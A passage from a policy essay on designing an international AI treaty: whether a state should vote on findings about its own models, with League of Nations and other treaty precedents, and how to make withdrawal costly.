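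An exclusion rule would be drastic in an organisation like that, because it would hand the decision to members who held 39 per cent of the votes. It would also be hard to apply, because if the members jointly owned the model, all of them would be accused states. Forethought wants to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship, which is a good reason to limit that country's votes, but a cap on any one member's share would suit a joint project better than exclusion.

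### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has offered to let other states vote on its models. On 26 September 2026, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not working with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Yet the two governments had just agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

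Trump sounded more flexible in early November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His objection is to restrictions that bind only Americans, so a rule that also stopped Chinese developers would at least partly meet it.

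On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but reports differ on what kind of regulation he rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. A president who opposes only globalist regulation could still make a deal with China. But in both versions he also opposed any attempt to control or stifle the technology and promised not to allow it, which seems to rule out a halt.

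Xi has been more open to cooperation. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the same meeting he urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control. He also called AI an engine of growth and wanted industries to adopt it more widely. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but that neither government has explained how this would work. Such coordination leaves each government in charge of its own developers. China would give up far more by accepting a council's findings, and its support for talks is not evidence that it would accept them.

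Britain has the most ambitious current plan. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
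- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The checks by independent experts come closest to a determination, but the announcement does not mention thresholds, halts or voting. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) therefore argues that Britain needs the support of both.

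The American objection to the UN's scientific panel suggests how hard it will be to get a leading AI state to accept the rule. The panel only assesses existing research and has no power to test a model, but the US delegate still registered a "strong objection" on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's delegate asked the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capabilities.

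The panel's appointment also raised a conflict of interest. Ukraine's delegate complained that the expert Russia nominated had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could oppose that expert only by opposing the whole panel, and it abstained. An AI agreement should let members challenge testers individually.

### Japan and the League in 1933

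The main objection to an exclusion rule is that it takes away a state's vote when that state cares most about the result. A government that foresees this will stay out of the agreement, or leave before a finding can hurt it. A halt is of little use without the leading developer, so the rule could destroy the agreement.

Japan left the League of Nations after the Assembly condemned its conduct in Manchuria without counting its vote, but this case supports only part of the objection.

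Japan knew the rule when it joined the League of Nations as a founding member with a permanent seat on the Council, because Article 15 had always excluded the parties to a dispute from the vote. In November 1931, when its own vote still counted, Japan proposed the commission of inquiry that the Council sent to Manchuria. It questioned the use of Article 15 early in 1932 but stayed in the League for another year. By the time the commission published its report that October, Japan had recognised Manchukuo, the puppet state it had set up in Manchuria.

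On 20 February 1933, the Japanese cabinet decided to leave the League if the Assembly adopted a report that built on the commission's work. The report called on Japan to withdraw its troops to the zone around its railway, and on League members not to recognise Manchukuo. On 24 February, 42 states voted for the report, Japan voted against it and Siam abstained. The Japanese delegation then walked out.

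Japan left the League because of the condemnation. It would probably also have left if the League had counted its vote under majority rule, since it would still have lost 42 to 1. Exclusion mattered because the League otherwise required unanimity, so counting Japan's vote would have blocked the report and removed Japan's reason to leave. The objection therefore applies to any procedure that can produce an unwelcome finding, including a majority vote in which the accused state takes part.

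Japan also lost little by leaving. The Covenant required two years' notice, but this did not restrain Japan, whose army overran the neighbouring province of Jehol within weeks of the vote. Japan also kept the Pacific islands that it governed under a League mandate. The report imposed no sanctions, so Japan had no penalty to escape by leaving. It gave up its place over a published judgement, which is a reason to doubt that a purely factual finding about an AI model would provoke little resistance.

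Italy did not leave as quickly as Japan. In October 1935 the other members of the Council found, over Italy's dissent, that it had gone to war in Ethiopia in breach of the Covenant. Some fifty states then imposed sanctions, a much heavier penalty than Japan faced. Italy remained a member until December 1937, well after the sanctions had ended. An adverse finding does not always drive a great power out, and how soon it leaves depends on what else it wants from the organisation.

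More recently, the United States and China have preferred to remain in the organization or treaty and disregard the ruling. When Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contra rebels, the United States withdrew from the case in 1985 and ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. It lost in 1986 and vetoed draft Security Council resolutions that called on it to comply, but it never left the UN. China refused to take part when the Philippines began arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013. The tribunal ruled mostly for the Philippines in 2016. China called the ruling null and void, and is still a party to the treaty under which the Philippines brought the case. A drafter should expect a leading AI state to do the same, and worry at least as much about a member that keeps its seat and continues training as about one that leaves.

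A leading AI state might also refuse to join. The US Senate rejected the League in March 1920, when 49 senators voted for the treaty and 35 against, seven votes short of the required two thirds. Most opponents objected to the promise to defend other members, and the exclusion rule was not the main issue. But senators did care who would vote, and they had attached a reservation under which the United States would not be bound by a League finding in its dispute with another member if that member, or any part of its empire, had voted. They evidently wanted the British dominions excluded along with Britain. American senators considering an AI treaty would probably want China's partners excluded along with China.

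### Applying the rule to both powers

The rule would also stop China from voting on its own models, which is the obvious reply to an American refusal. But the exchange is fair only if both countries expect to need such a vote about equally often, and the American lead of around seven months makes that unlikely.

Whether a halt erases that lead depends on which developers it covers. Suppose an American company crosses the threshold in March, and a Chinese company would cross it in October. If only the American company stops, the Chinese company catches up in October. If all frontier developers stop in March, the American lead survives, but China has to accept a halt while it is behind. So the United States has a reason to refuse a halt that covers only the accused state's developer, and China has a reason to refuse a general one.

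The general halt still has the clear advantage that a government voting for it also stops its own developers, so it cannot use the vote simply to overtake a rival. This would do more to keep the other members honest than excluding them would. Even China may accept a short general pause, since everyone loses the same amount of time. A long one would keep countries in their current ranking, and China would want something in return, such as access to advanced chips.

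### Consent in advance and automatic triggers

States might also accept exclusion before they know when it will be used against them. The United States and China both did this when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars an inspected state from helping decide whether to block a challenge inspection.

But Congress then took back part of what the United States had agreed to. The law that put the convention into effect in 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security interests. The MIRI draft cites the same law as evidence that the United States can make its companies obey a treaty. The law does show that, but it is equally good evidence that Congress will let the United States avoid some of its obligations. A drafter should ask for the implementing laws before the treaty takes effect, and could make it a condition that they contain no such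 power. The Senate might then refuse its consent, but the other governments would find out before they had given anything up.

The arbitration between the Philippines and China shows a further limit, since advance consent kept the case going without China but did not make China accept the outcome. China had consented in advance to compulsory arbitration, with some exceptions, but still contested everything about the case, including the appointments. When it refused to choose an arbitrator, the president of the law of the sea tribunal chose one for it, as the treaty provided. Chinese officials attacked his role because he was Japanese and Japan had its own disputes with China.

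A trigger that needs no vote is attractive because no state has to be excluded from voting. The best example is the "snapback" in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China supported the resolution even though they could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

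France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted got only four votes in September, so the sanctions returned. Russia and China then refused to recognise them. Permanent members will therefore agree in advance to an arrangement that makes their vetoes useless, but two of them rejected the result even when the target was Iran. Permanent members would surely be slower to accept an arrangement aimed at themselves.

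For AI, an automatic trigger moves the dispute to the earlier stage when members choose the tests and the threshold. The United States and China would both insist on a say in that choice. Giving them one is much easier to justify than giving them a vote on a particular model, because no model is under review yet. But it also gives them a chance to set the threshold so high that no model crosses it soon. Somebody also still has to run the tests, and most of the pressure would then fall on them.

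The accused state would give up less if it were excluded only from the finding of fact. It would have no vote on the test result but would keep its full vote on any halt beyond the first sixty days. In the council described above, the United States and 11 allies could then block an extension. The American government probably could not be persuaded to accept more than this, and even this may be too much, since it objected to a panel of scientists with no power to test anything. Japan's reaction to the League's report also suggests that a government may resent a finding that carries no penalty. But a finding would be useful by itself, because other governments would know what they face and a company would find it awkward to release a model that independent testers had publicly called dangerous.

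### The price of leaving

If leaving is too easy, the agreement can set strict conditions on withdrawal. Article XV of the 2025 draft agreement lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice when "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. During that year, the state must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or destroy them, under the supervision of the technical body and the council. After it withdraws, the other parties can still use force against it if they have evidence that it is developing superintelligence.

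The drafters also suggest ways to enforce this in advance. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the parties could move important data centres to third countries that would seize them if a state left. Requiring approval for chips is the most promising option, because governments can reverse a refusal and don't have to enter the country to enforce it. The locks on the chips would have to withstand an owner with physical possession of them and a government's resources, and current chips have no locks that robust.

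The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The United States would be far harder to punish. Its developers depend on foreign chip suppliers, but those suppliers' governments rely on American protection and would be very reluctant to cut off supplies. China is more vulnerable because it already has trouble getting advanced chips. Chinese negotiators would know that an exit penalty would therefore bind China more tightly than the United States.

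Like the exclusion rule, severe penalties also give a government a reason not to sign, and the prospect of losing its data centres is a stronger reason than the prospect of losing a vote. Benefits that end when a state leaves are a better inducement, because they give it a reason to join as well as to stay. For China, one such benefit is access to chips. For the United States, the main one is that inspectors can look inside Chinese laboratories.

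The treaty can at least prevent a state from leaving to escape a particular finding. Under the International Criminal Court's rule, withdrawal takes a year and does not end cases already under way. The Philippines left in March 2019 while the court's prosecutor was examining killings in its campaign against drugs. Six years later Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant and put him on a plane to The Hague. The arrest happened only because Duterte had fallen out with the government that succeeded his, but the court could not have issued the warrant without the rule.

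An AI agreement could provide:

*A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice. Until the notice expires, all of its obligations continue, including any pause. Withdrawal does not end a review that began before the notice expired, and the testers shall publish their finding whether or not the state takes part.*

A twelve-month notice period is longer than the current American lead. A government that gave notice of withdrawal to free its developers from a pause would have to either wait while any rivals that were not paused caught up, or break the agreement openly.
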